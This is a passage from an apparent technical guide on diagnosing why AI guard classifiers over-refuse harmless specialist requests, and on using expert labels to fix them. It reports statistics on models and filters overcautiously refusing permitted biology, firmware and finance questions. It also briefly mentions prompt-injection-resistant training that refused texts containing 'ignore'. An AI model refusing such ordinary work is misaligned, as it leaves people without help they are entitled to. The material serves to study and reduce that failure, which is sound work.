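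The same study gives a reason to be careful with XSTest. WildGuard's precision was 98.4% on XSTest but 39.9% on OR-Bench. The safe prompts in XSTest use about the same mix of safe-associated and harm-associated words as WildGuard's safe training examples, while those in OR-Bench lean heavily toward harm-associated words. The two collections also differ in other ways, so vocabulary may explain only part of the gap.

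*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) uses harmless test prompts that each contain one, two or three words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. The guard model Granite Guardian flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. The percentages imply 2 and 12 prompts out of 113, a difference that chance would produce only about 1% of the time. But the two sets contain different prompts, and the tasks in the second set may also have been more suspicious.

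Changing one term while keeping the task the same removes that doubt. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a good test case. StruQ, a method for training models to resist prompt injection, led a model to refuse about 70% of harmless texts that contained words such as "ignore". One of these texts was documentation on how to "ignore whitespace differences" when comparing two versions of a file. A tester can replace "ignore" with "skip" and submit both versions. If the system refuses only the original, the word made the difference. The same method could show whether chemical names in the symptom lists caused the unexplained rare-disease blocks.

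Any edit can move a score a little, so the tester should also replace a few neutral words for comparison. If the system returns only a verdict, the useful pairs are those in which the verdict changes. If the words had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely. Six changes would then all go the same way about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶), and five would do so about 6% of the time, just missing the usual 5% standard.

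Activation probes can have the same fault. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUC of such probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than guessing, when the researchers changed the vocabulary. The probes now usually scored harmless prompts as more likely to be harmful than the harmful ones, presumably because the harmless prompts contained the alarming words.

The usual remedy is to train on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) paired harmful prompts with 155,769 harmless ones, keeping the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible and changing only the purpose. However, it also excluded operational content from the harmless prompts. A classifier trained this way might learn to treat procedural detail as a sign of harm, and real laboratory and firmware requests are full of such detail. Harmless training examples for a specialist field need to include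 the detail its members use.

Training on more varied data looks more promising than suppressing the influence of particular words after training. Tasawong and colleagues estimated how much of WildGuard's score came from vocabulary by scoring each prompt with its words shuffled, then subtracted that amount. At full strength, the correction for harm-associated words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but cut recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Such words do carry some information about harm, so discounting them can make a classifier miss harmful prompts. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that one kind of wording almost always carried the "unharmful" label in two guard training sets, and that guards trained on broader data relied on it less.

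### Too few harmless examples from the field

A classifier can also flag a whole field because nearly all its training text from that field was harmful. Suppose its training data include 200 requests about bootloaders, all from people writing malware, while the harmless examples are recipes, essays and web programming. Any bootloader question will then resemble the harmful examples more than the harmless ones, and no single word will be the cause.

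Changing one term has little effect in this case, because the rest of the request still belongs to the field. Comparing scores on nearby harmless topics is more informative. A tester might start with bootloader signature checks, then try memory maps, ordinary C programming and finally spreadsheets. If missing examples are the cause, scores should be high throughout the field and fall outside it. If one word is the cause, scores should rise wherever it appears, even in a question about spreadsheets.

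A developer can also find the training examples closest to a flagged request by computing embeddings for the request and every training example, then reading the 20 or so nearest examples with their labels. If all the close examples are harmful and the nearest harmless ones come from other subjects, the training set needs more harmless examples from the request's field. The embedding analysis of refusals in the student defense competition was similar, but it compared requests with one another, so it could not show what the models had learned from.

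As another check, Geirhos and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell two datasets apart, which here would be the field's harmless requests and the harmless part of the training data. If the second classifier succeeds, the datasets differ, but a firmware question differs from a recipe in many ways that may not cause false positives.

Extra general data does not replace examples from the field. When Choi and colleagues removed 27,887 human-written general examples from their guard model's training set, F1 on specialist prompts stayed at about 93%. Removing the field-specific examples instead lowered it to 85.3%. When the guard judged responses, removing the field-specific examples lowered F1 only from 92.7% to 92.0%. Access to the response may therefore make up for some missing field data, though the responses in that test may simply have been easier to classify. These scores,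 too, mainly reflect missed harm rather than false positives.

### An encoder that does not know the field

Many small classifiers consist of a text encoder, which turns a request into an embedding, and a final layer, which turns the embedding into a score. If the encoder was trained on little text from a field, it may give similar embeddings to requests with very different meanings. One warning sign is that the training examples nearest to a request are unrelated to it, such as questions about barbers appearing nearest to a question about financial haircuts.

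The best published case comes from protein design. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPIKE-Bench, a set of 631 prompts that ask for toxin proteins, and tests several filters on it. The paper also includes 300 harmless prompts, made by the same procedure from non-toxic proteins in the same public database.

Two of the filters were existing guard models, Llama-Guard-3-8B and ShieldGemma-9B. The researchers trained two others on a separate set of 300 toxin prompts and 300 harmless protein prompts. One used BERT-large, a general text encoder. The other, BioSafe-Guard, used an encoder of the same size already trained on biomedical papers. The table shows the results with Google's Gemini 3 Flash behind each filter. The biology exam is the biology part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU question set.

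| Filter | Toxin prompts refused | Harmless protein prompts refused | Biology exam score | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 1.8% | 94.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 85.1% | 11.3% | 94.0% | 2.8% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 28.2% | 9.3% | 94.0% | 4.4% |
| General BERT classifier | 97.5% | 0.7% | 55.5% | 0.4% |
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 1.0% | 93.2% | 0.4% |

The general BERT classifier blocked 2 of 300 harmless protein prompts (95% Wilson interval 0.2% to 2.4%), the best result of any filter on those prompts, but it lowered Gemini's biology exam score by 38.5 points. If blocked questions count as wrong answers, the classifier must have blocked between 38.5% and 44.5% of the exam. The upper figure assumes it also blocked every question Gemini would have got wrong without it. Two other models lost 33.9 and 26.1 points with the same classifier.

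The protein test missed this because its harmless prompts closely resembled the training data. The same procedure produced both, and every prompt asked for a protein design. Many rules can separate toxins from other proteins in such a set. The harmful prompts concerned venoms and bacterial toxins, many of which act on nerves or blood, while the harmless ones tended to concern enzymes and the machinery that reads genes. A classifier could have learned to flag anything about animals, nerves or blood and still have passed. It would then also flag an exam question about nerve impulses. This explanation is untested, but reading the blocked exam questions would quickly confirm or refute it.

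The failure also did not show up on XSTest, because its everyday questions contain very little biology. It showed up on the exam questions because they were close to the field but outside the narrow set of prompts used in training.

Quan and colleagues conclude that an encoder trained on biomedical text is critical for preserving harmless uses. Their comparison supports this fairly well, since the biomedical classifier and the general BERT had the same size and training prompts. But the published settings list only one random seed, so another run of the general BERT might have done better or worse. The training prompts also included no ordinary biology questions. Adding a few hundred and retraining would show whether the general encoder was inadequate or just needed more varied examples.

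The guard models had the opposite fault. They blocked about a tenth of the harmless protein prompts but left the exam score unchanged, so a tester who used only exam questions would have found nothing wrong. The researchers attribute these errors to a lack of biosecurity knowledge, but the guard models also differ from the trained classifiers in size, training data and policy. Policy wording matters for ShieldGemma, which caught 50.9% of the toxin prompts under a generic policy on dangerous content and only about 25% under the policy the researchers used in the main comparison.

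The researchers acknowledge that SPIKE-Bench relies mainly on a single English prompt template. The published toxin prompts all describe a protein at length and end with the same request for a bare sequence. BioSafe-Guard's 1.0% is therefore its false-positive rate for harmless requests in that form. Neither these prompts nor the exam questions resemble what a biologist writes when pasting in a failed protocol and asking what went wrong. Before using such a classifier, a laboratory should rewrite some of the harmless tasks in its own words and run them again.

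### Labels from people or models who cannot judge the content

Incorrect labels cause a classifier to learn the wrong distinctions if they are in the training data, and make its correct verdicts look like errors if they are in the test set.

One of BioSafe-Guard's three false positives concerned a protein that *Staphylococcus aureus* uses to stop immune cells from moving toward an infection. The prompt counted as harmless because the protein's database entry had no toxin keyword and a software tool predicted that the protein was not toxic. A biosecurity specialist might well have labeled the prompt dual-use. Because there were only three false positives, changing that label would cut the measured false positive rate by a third.

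Disputed labels also turn up in general safety tests. *GLiGuard* reviews the prompts labelled harmful that its guard model let through and finds some that hardly seem harmful. One used the phrase "wipe out the competition", and another asked for personal data about the fictional character Frodo Baggins.

Noticing such mistakes takes more knowledge in specialist fields. One of the harmful examples published by Choi and colleagues is a question about arbitrage betting, which exploits price differences between bookmakers to guarantee a profit. Even according to the attached explanation, the practice isn't always illegal. A guard model trained on many such labels would learn to flag questions about legal financial practices.

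Choi and colleagues report very high agreement between their labeling models and their finance experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. The experts were revising labels that the models had already assigned, and the researchers had dropped examples on which the models disagreed. Both steps probably raised the agreement.

For some material, language models cannot supply useful labels. Quan and colleagues asked five models whether each of 631 answers from Gemini 3 Flash was a genuine biosecurity threat. A series of specialized programs had marked 320 of the answers as predicted toxins. Four of the models flagged at most four of these each. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 56, but it also flagged 49 of the other 311 answers, which is almost the same rate (17.5% and 15.8%). The programs' predictions are not laboratory results, but the models' answers could not replace those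 predictions.

High recall can hide the same weakness. When asked only whether a protein sequence was biologically plausible, GLM-3-Turbo identified every plausible sequence because it called almost all sequences plausible.

To test for bad labels, experts use the policy to relabel a random sample of requests without seeing the old label or the classifier's verdict. The most important cases are those where the old label and the verdict disagree. If the experts usually agree with the classifier in these cases, the problem is in the test set. If they agree with the old label, the classifier has made a real error, and they can relabel the nearest training examples to see whether it learned the error from them.

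### Errors hidden inside a good average

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one.

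About 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had a chest drain, so the result mostly measured how well the model did on patients who were already being treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a labeled class contains unrecognized subgroups on which a model may perform very differently.

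A label such as "harmless biology" or "harmless code" can also hide differences between subgroups. For example, Anthropic's models have refused structure prediction and enzyme design requests at different rates.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the subgroups in advance and label the test set accordingly, which works only for groups they think of. They can read the errors and look for a pattern, as the radiologist did, though they may overlook a rare one. A program can also sort the test examples into clusters by their embeddings and compare the clusters' error rates.

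Clustering partly recovered the chest-drain problem. Drains appeared in 17% of cases in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. The same method found almost nothing on X-rays of bones and joints. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a basic limitation: training makes networks ignore details that seem irrelevant to the task. The embedding may therefore lack the detail behind the errors.

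Specialist fields may have too few examples for clustering. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used only clusters of more than 100 examples, and a firmware team may not have 100 harmless requests in total. The team could more realistically read every false positive and sort them by task, device and wording. If it compares 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, about one will look unusual by chance, so it should confirm any pattern on new requests.

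A classifier can perform poorly on a subgroup for several reasons. In the X-ray studies, the weak subgroups were rare, had poor labels, had only subtle distinguishing features, or lacked a misleading clue that the model had learned to rely on. After finding a weak subgroup, the tester still has to look for the cause by changing terms in the input, inspecting the nearest training examples and checking labels within the subgroup.

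*Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes GroupDRO as the standard training method for subgroups with unequal error rates. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all examples, while GroupDRO minimizes the error of whichever group currently has the highest error. It requires a group label for each example, and the error estimate for a group with 15 examples is so noisy that training may fit only those examples. For a rare field, collecting more examples is probably the better first step.

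| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule covers the flagged requests, or they score just above the threshold | A policy drawn wide on purpose | Rewrite the rule with detailed harmless exceptions, then retrain |
| Replacing one term changes the verdict although the task stays the same | Vocabulary that stands in for harm | Train on harmful and harmless examples that share terms and procedural detail |
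| Scores are high across the field whatever the wording, and the nearest harmless training examples come from other subjects | Too few harmless examples from the field | Add real harmless requests and keep some back for testing |
| The classifier passes a narrow test but blocks neighboring topics, and a specialist encoder trained on the same data does not | An encoder that does not know the field | Use an encoder trained on the field's texts, and add neighboring topics to training and testing |
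| Experts often side with the classifier against the label, or reject the labels of nearby training examples | Labels from people or models who cannot judge the content | Correct the labels and recalculate the error rates before retraining |
| The overall rate is low, but errors concentrate in one task, device or type of request | A subgroup hidden by the average | Report the subgroup separately, find the cause within it and collect more examples |

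## Using experts to write the rules and label the cases

Rewriting a rule, correcting labels and adding harmless examples all require someone who can understand the requests. In a specialist field few people can, so the developer has to plan how to use their time. Experts first help draft the rules and the exceptions. They then label a small pilot set, each working alone, and the developer measures how often they disagree. The experts settle the disagreements, and the developer rewrites the rules that caused them. The developer then makes training data from the rules, retrains the classifier and tests it on cases the experts set aside.

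Labeling cases before the rules are settled can waste much of the work. For example, if a firmware team labels 500 requests before anyone has decided whether reading out a device's memory is allowed, a later decision could make many of those labels wrong.

### Anthropic's August 2026 rewrite

Anthropic followed much of this procedure when it rewrote the biology classifier on Fable 5. It detailed the harmless exceptions, used expert comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. This cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic expected the largest improvement on everyday health and educational questions, such as what a lab result means. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5.

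The announcement gives no miss rate, so nobody outside the company can tell from it whether the new classifier misses more of the requests it should catch. It says only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. If the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 100 of them on requests the policy is meant to stop, an 85% drop would remove 850. If all 850 were on harmless requests, the new classifier would still catch all 100. If 50 of them were on requests the policy is meant to stop, it would miss half of those the old one caught, with the same 85% drop. The announcement also leaves out how many experts commented and how often they disagreed.

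OpenAI has described using experts in a similar way. Specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism helped shape its policies, and trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology helped create and check its evaluation data. Its account also doesn't show how much the experts improved the classifiers. Google DeepMind does not seem to have published anything comparable, though outside testers noticed a change in its safeguards.

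Those testers work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 542 prompts written by 15 experts with doctorates. Models should refuse 398 of the prompts for general users and answer the other 144. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the first group in May 2026 and 73.5% in July. None of its refusals in May came from blocks outside the model, but nearly all of those in July did. Its answers to the harmless prompts hardly changed.

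SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports the opposite change in Claude Opus 5.5. The model answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, while its refusals of the hazardous ones stayed near 99%. These figures cover a different model and a later update, so they can't fill in the number missing from the August announcement, but they do show that a developer could have reported both rates. The hazardous prompts include no attempts to get around the safeguards, so the steady refusal rate is weak evidence of how the model would respond to determined attackers.

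### Drafting rules that two people read the same way

According to *Thomson* (2026), an analysis of guidelines for human evaluation in language research found that 77% had at least one of eight common flaws, such as ambiguous definitions and missing edge cases. In a dual-use field such as firmware, a labeling rule like "flag requests that could help an attacker" has both flaws, because almost any detailed answer could help an attacker.

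In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question. For each of 430 known software vulnerabilities, they considered a request for a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. Three security experts assumed that a model had answered correctly and judged how much work would remain before someone could misuse the result.

| Level | What a correct, minimal answer provides | Who could finish the attack |
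|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof that the flaw exists, such as a crash | An expert exploit developer |
| 2 | A limited foothold | A seasoned vulnerability researcher |
| 3 | A dangerous capability that still needs adapting | An experienced offensive security engineer |
| 4 | Direct misuse, or misuse after trivial changes | A competent engineer or basic operator |

The experts had to start from the least dangerous answer that would still be correct and use the last column to break ties. They also had to ignore any stated purpose, such as "for research", since anyone can type that. Even a true statement of purpose may not show that a request is safe. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons.

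Saebo and colleagues then tested whether the scale's levels corresponded to real help, which few labeling projects do. They gave two AI models working proofs of concept and asked them to build full exploits. With level 4 material, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes rose from 15 to 26 of 27 tasks, and MiMo V2.6 Pro's rose from 21 to 26. With level 3 material, DeepSeek's successes rose from 14 to 17 of 24 tasks, and MiMo's rose from 11 to 18. DeepSeek's level 3 gain is small enough to be chance, but overall the experts' top two levels correspond to real help.

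The rules need to describe harmless content in as much detail as harmful content. Of the 24 harmless themes in *BioTIER*, 10 are deliberately close to the boundary, including general questions about virology, biosafety and bioweapons. Most of the harmless prompts that strict models refused were in these themes. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* suggests that defining the boundary better would reduce these refusals. That would probably help where a classifier is confused, but not where the developer blocks such questions on purpose as a safety margin.

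For firmware, experts might write that the classifier should allow requests to explain a bootloader's signature check and flag requests to bypass one on a device the user doesn't control. They would then have to decide what the classifier should do when a request doesn't mention who owns the device. They will spend most of their drafting time on cases like that.

### What non-expert labels do when harm is rare

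A developer without enough experts may use ordinary annotators who are right 95% of the time. Suppose these annotators label 10,000 requests, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Labeled harmful | Labeled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 harmless requests | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 |

Of the 590 "harmful" labels, 495 (84%) are wrong. The harmless group is so large that mislabeling 5% of it produces far more "harmful" labels than the few real cases do. A classifier trained on these labels would learn what counts as harmful mostly from harmless requests.

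The same labels would make a test set badly misleading. A perfect classifier would flag only the 100 harmful requests. Those include just 95 of the 590 requests labeled harmful, so its measured recall would be 16%.

Taking the majority label from three annotators helps if their mistakes are unrelated. Each majority label would then be right about 99.3% of the time, and the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong would fall to 42%. But people who don't know a field tend to make the same mistakes. If all three think that "exploit the cache" describes an attack, when it can mean making good use of fast memory, the vote won't correct the mistake. Their errors will also be concentrated in requests that use alarming technical words, which teaches the classifier to treat the words themselves as signs of harm, the shortcut it most needs to avoid.

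Experts can correct nearly all the wrong labels by rereading only the 590 requests labeled harmful, which is about 6% of the work of relabeling everything. Five harmful requests would remain among the 9,410 labeled harmless, and finding those takes a different kind of sampling.

### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two people label the same way, but it can be misleading when one label is much more common. Suppose two firmware experts each label 100 requests. Both flag 5, both allow 85, and each flags 5 that the other allows, so they agree on 90%. But each flags only 10% of the requests, and two people flagging at random at that rate would agree on 82% on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9).

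Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, the experts agreed on 90% of requests and chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If half of 100 requests were harmful and the experts still agreed on 90, with 45 flagged by both and 45 allowed by both, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. A low kappa can therefore mean that the experts are confused or that one label is rare. In *Tool to assess risk of bias in studies*, raters agreed on 93% of judgments for one item, but the weighted kappa was 0.32.

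Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea for more than two people, missing labels and ordered scales:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

On an ordered scale, a disagreement between levels 1 and 4 counts for more than one between levels 1 and 2. As with kappa, a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance.

The three experts in *CyberDualEval* agreed with an alpha of 0.615 (95% interval 0.560 to 0.665). Pairs of experts chose the same level 52.5% of the time. When Saebo and colleagues grouped levels 1 and 2 as safe and levels 3 and 4 as risky, pairs agreed 82.4% of the time. Two experienced people with a detailed rubric therefore disagreed about whether a request was safe or risky in more than one case in six.

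Ordinary safety content is easier to label consistently. Two annotators for *SalamahBench* (2026), a test of Arabic language models, agreed on 94.4% of 500 harmful-or-harmless labels, with a kappa of 0.82. A rough calculation from the final labels in *CyberDualEval* gives a kappa of about 0.62 for its safe-or-risky split. The gap is in the expected direction, but the two studies differ in much more than subject.

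If each request has a right answer and the experts' mistakes are unrelated, agreement of 82.4% implies that each expert is right about 90% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 97% of the time, which is a good reason to have several experts label boundary cases. Experts who were only 90% accurate on ordinary traffic would do even more damage than the annotators in the 84% calculation above. In practice they should be far more accurate on that traffic, since most harmless requests are nowhere near the boundary.

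Agreement can be very low even among specialists. In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, experts rated AI answers about pregnancy and rheumatic disease. For three of the chatbots, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) was between −0.03 and 0.05 for clinical safety. If nearly all the answers got high marks for safety, as the title suggests, the rarity of low marks could explain much of the low kappa.

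### Settling disputes and testing the result

A pilot set of about 50 requests is enough to expose the worst rules. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three experts each labeled 50 samples and then discussed the ambiguous ones until they agreed. The reported kappa of 0.74 is for samples on which all three had first chosen different labels, so it must reflect later votes. Agreement after a discussion is a poor test of the written rules, because the experts may be relying on what they said in it. The developer should measure agreement again on new requests, preferably with someone who missed the discussion.

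Recording which rule each expert applied helps developers resolve disagreements over labels. If most disagreements involve one rule, such as one on whether checking a patch counts as attacking it, developers should rewrite that rule. If two experts read a rule the same way but disagree about how dangerous the answer is, clearer wording won't help, and the experts need more evidence or a third opinion.

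In a group discussion, senior people's views can easily prevail because of their rank. The Delphi method reduces this problem by having experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, includes sample wording for describing such a panel, with the number of experts, their backgrounds and the number of rounds. Anthropic's August announcement lacked those details and would have been much more informative with them.

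Experts can also agree on a wrong label. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) had two people label 27,819 cases, and they agreed on 85.5%. A further review covered the 4,032 disagreements and 932 cases where the two agreed but a model's assessment differed. Using a model this way is sensible because it only selects cases for people to look at again.

Training on the rules can make less experienced labelers more useful. In *Effect of standardized training*, inexperienced raters judged flaws in medical trials after intensive or minimal training. Their agreement with experienced raters (kappa) ranged across the items from 0.41 to 0.90 after intensive training and from 0.10 to 0.81 after minimal training. Agreement was higher with intensive training on every item, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. A firmware team could train engineers from nearby fields to label the clear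 cases and save its few specialists for the rest.

Once the rules are stable, a language model can write many training examples from them. In Anthropic's first study of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the harmless part of the constitution before training a chemical-weapons classifier. Specialists should still read a sample of the generated requests, because a model may produce neat, polite questions about bootloaders, whereas real engineers paste in a log and write "why does this hang".

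The kept-back cases must stay out of both the training data and the discussion of the rules. They should include harmless, borderline and harmful requests, and the developer should run the old and new classifiers on all of them and report both error rates. A developer who checks every small revision against the same cases will gradually fit the classifier to them, so a second batch is worth keeping for the final test. Marshall and colleagues similarly keep a hidden set because it could reveal whether a developer has trained on the *BioTIER* prompts.

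### How to spend 600 expert labels

Labeled requests can be used to measure a classifier or to improve it. Measurement needs a random sample, but training benefits more from requests that are difficult for the classifier, so the best requests for one purpose are often poor for the other.

Active learning means choosing difficult requests for labeling. Suppose requests lie along a line from harmless to harmful, and the classifier has to find the point where the label changes. An expert who labels the middle request rules out half of the line, and labeling the middle of what is left halves it again. After 10 such labels, the uncertainty is about a thousandth of the line, compared with about a tenth after 10 random labels. MIT CSAIL's *Growing or Compressing Datasets* gives the uncertainty after n labels in the ideal case as 2⁻ⁿ for active learning and 1/n for random labeling.

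The practical gain can still be large, even though real requests don't lie on a line and the ideal case assumes correct labels, which are hardest to get near the boundary. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a blog post about Google's research, describes replacing about 100,000 crowd labels with 250 to 450 expert labels. A language model first labeled a large pool of examples, and the researchers used clustering to find similar examples with different labels. Experts judged those examples, and the researchers retrained the model and repeated the process.

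Suppose a classifier sees 20,000 firmware requests in a month, flags 1,000 and lets 19,000 through. After the pilot, the developer has 600 expert labels left. One reasonable division is:

| Labels | Requests | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Flagged requests, chosen at random | Estimate how many flags are wrong |
| 250 | Allowed requests, chosen at random | Look for misses |
| 200 | 100 uncertain or disputed requests, two experts each | Improve the training data and the rules |

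If the experts find that 120 of the 150 flagged requests are harmless, about 80% of flags are wrong, with a 95% Wilson interval of 73% to 86%. That would mean roughly 800 false positives and 200 correct flags a month.

If all 250 allowed requests in the sample are harmless, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on harmful ones at 1.2%, or 228 of the month's 19,000 allowed requests. With 200 correct flags, recall could then be as low as 47%. A clean random sample can therefore rule out very low recall, but it can't show that a classifier catches most rare harm. To show that, the developer needs the harmful cases that experts wrote and kept back. A second expert should also check any apparent miss in the random sample, because one wrong label would add 76 misses to the monthly estimate.

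Some of the 100 difficult requests should have scores close to the threshold, and others should be requests for which two classifiers gave different results or two pilot experts disagreed. The developer should remove near-duplicates so that experts don't label ten versions of the same odd request. Requests with scores near the threshold won't include confident mistakes, such as a harmless memory dump with a score of 0.99. The random sample of flagged requests can include those mistakes, and experts can write new training examples like them while the originals stay in the test set.

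Estimates of error rates should exclude all 200 labels on difficult requests. If the experts call 45 of the 100 requests harmful, that figure applies only to requests chosen for their difficulty.

How a team divides its expert labels should depend on the problem. A team that already knows its classifier flags nearly everything can use fewer labels to measure flags and more for training. If a team is about to loosen a rule, it should label more of the allowed traffic, because new misses will appear there.

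### Why complaints are not enough

Complaints are often the first sign of a problem, and they can be very specific. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 refused a question about using saponin, which breaks open human cells, to prepare patient samples for genetic testing. The other models in the comparison answered it, and an expert molecular biologist graded their answers. The post includes the full prompt, which makes the question a good test case.

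People complain when a classifier blocks them. Someone who got help with an attack won't report it, and neither will most users whose harmless requests went through. A developer who retrains only on complaints will keep adding harmless examples and never learn what the looser classifier lets through. The number of complaints also doesn't give a false-positive rate, because complaints come mainly from people who know that a classifier blocked them and have the time to write about it.

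Random samples of all traffic have the opposite weakness, since they contain very little specialist work. Sharma and colleagues measured needless refusals on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude conversations and found an increase of 0.38 percentage points. If one conversation in 10,000 were about firmware, a sample of that size would have a 61% chance of containing none. The developer has to first identify the field's traffic and then sample from it, including the requests that the classifier allowed.

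### Labels written by language models

Language models can label thousands of requests cheaply, and they often agree with one another. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) had five models sort 3,133 prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge. Fleiss' kappa was 0.876, and all five models agreed on 69.3% of the prompts.

That is much higher than the agreement among the security experts, but the question was much easier. A reader can usually tell whether a prompt asks for a program without knowing how dangerous the program would be. Young and Moody also report that every prompt received a majority label, which is guaranteed when five judges choose between two labels.

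In the cited comparison with human annotators, which covers general conversations, GPT-4's safety ratings correlated with the reference labels at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the median annotator. So a model can probably replace an average annotator on everyday content. The toxin-protein test described earlier is a better guide to specialist work, and the models' labels in that test were almost useless.

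Models are most useful before and after the experts' work. They can sort traffic by field, find near-duplicates and flag labels that seem inconsistent with a written rule. But experts who see a model's answer before giving their own may just accept it. *CyberDualEval* used a labeling page that showed a model's answer only on request and recorded whether the expert had viewed it before labeling. Comparing labels given with and without that help would show how much the model influenced the experts, but the comparison could be skewed if they asked for help mainly on difficult cases.

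### Bias, cost and dangerous material

Experts disagree partly about values. Security specialists can estimate how much an answer would help an attacker, but that doesn't determine how much risk a company should accept. Saebo and colleagues therefore left the cutoff between safe and risky adjustable. In biology, Wintermute and colleagues similarly expect a public assistant and a platform for verified scientists to use different limits. If experts rate the level of danger and the developer openly sets the cutoff, the two decisions stay separate, and the old labels remain usable when the policy changes.

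Experts may favor access for their own field. A virologist who loses an hour a day to false positives has a reason to label a borderline request harmless, while a biosecurity specialist may lean the other way. Nobody seems to have measured how much either bias affects classifier labels. A developer could find out by having both groups label the same requests independently and comparing how often each group chooses "allow". A panel drawn entirely from one employer or one side of the debate can't provide this check, even if its members agree closely with each other.

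Even a balanced panel can misjudge where harm occurs. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with a large collection of reported incidents. Agreement between the two was 0.20 (weighted kappa, 90% interval −0.16 to 0.57). This is a reason to check experts' rules against real misuse when such cases turn up. It does not show that the experts were wrong, because only 17 risks were measurable and reported incidents are an incomplete record.

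At five minutes a label, 600 labels would take one specialist 50 hours, or about a week of work, and four specialists about a day and a half each. Writing rules and settling disputes will take longer. A company that deploys a classifier to millions of people can pay for this work in most fields, but a small laboratory running its own guard model may have to settle for the pilot set and about 100 kept-back cases.

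Dangerous material is harder to manage because a good set of harmful test prompts shows an attacker which questions matter, and the answers can be even more dangerous. *BioDisclose* (2026) uses scenarios that avoid reproducing sensitive procedures where possible. Wintermute and colleagues published only two of their 107 tasks, and Marshall and colleagues used a code name for the theme that most models failed to refuse. Experts can often label a request without seeing a complete answer, which limits how much hazardous text the project creates.

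The labeling system needs protection too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 11 months on a system that contractors used to give feedback on its models. A labeling project may need to turn a classifier off to see what the model would have answered. It should do so only for named people and a fixed set of requests, with a log of every answer.

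## Checking confidence scores when labelled examples are few

Expert labels can also show how far to trust a classifier's confidence scores. Developers rely on these scores when they set a threshold or pass uncertain requests to a second classifier or a person. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence should be correct.

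Liu and colleagues explain how to read a score from a guard model. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token it could write next. The tester takes the logits z for the two label words, ignores the rest, and converts the pair into a score:

score = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

If a guard model's logits are 2.2 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", the score is 0.90, and the model labels the request unsafe with 90% confidence. A score of 0.10 means it labels the request safe, also with 90% confidence. Outsiders can usually calculate this score only for guard models they run themselves, because commercial classifiers often return a verdict without a score.

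### How an average hides a small field

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts N labeled requests into groups, or bins, by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of requests in bin b. Suppose a classifier labels 80 requests with 98% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and labels another 20 with 70% confidence and gets 65% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 8 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4 points.

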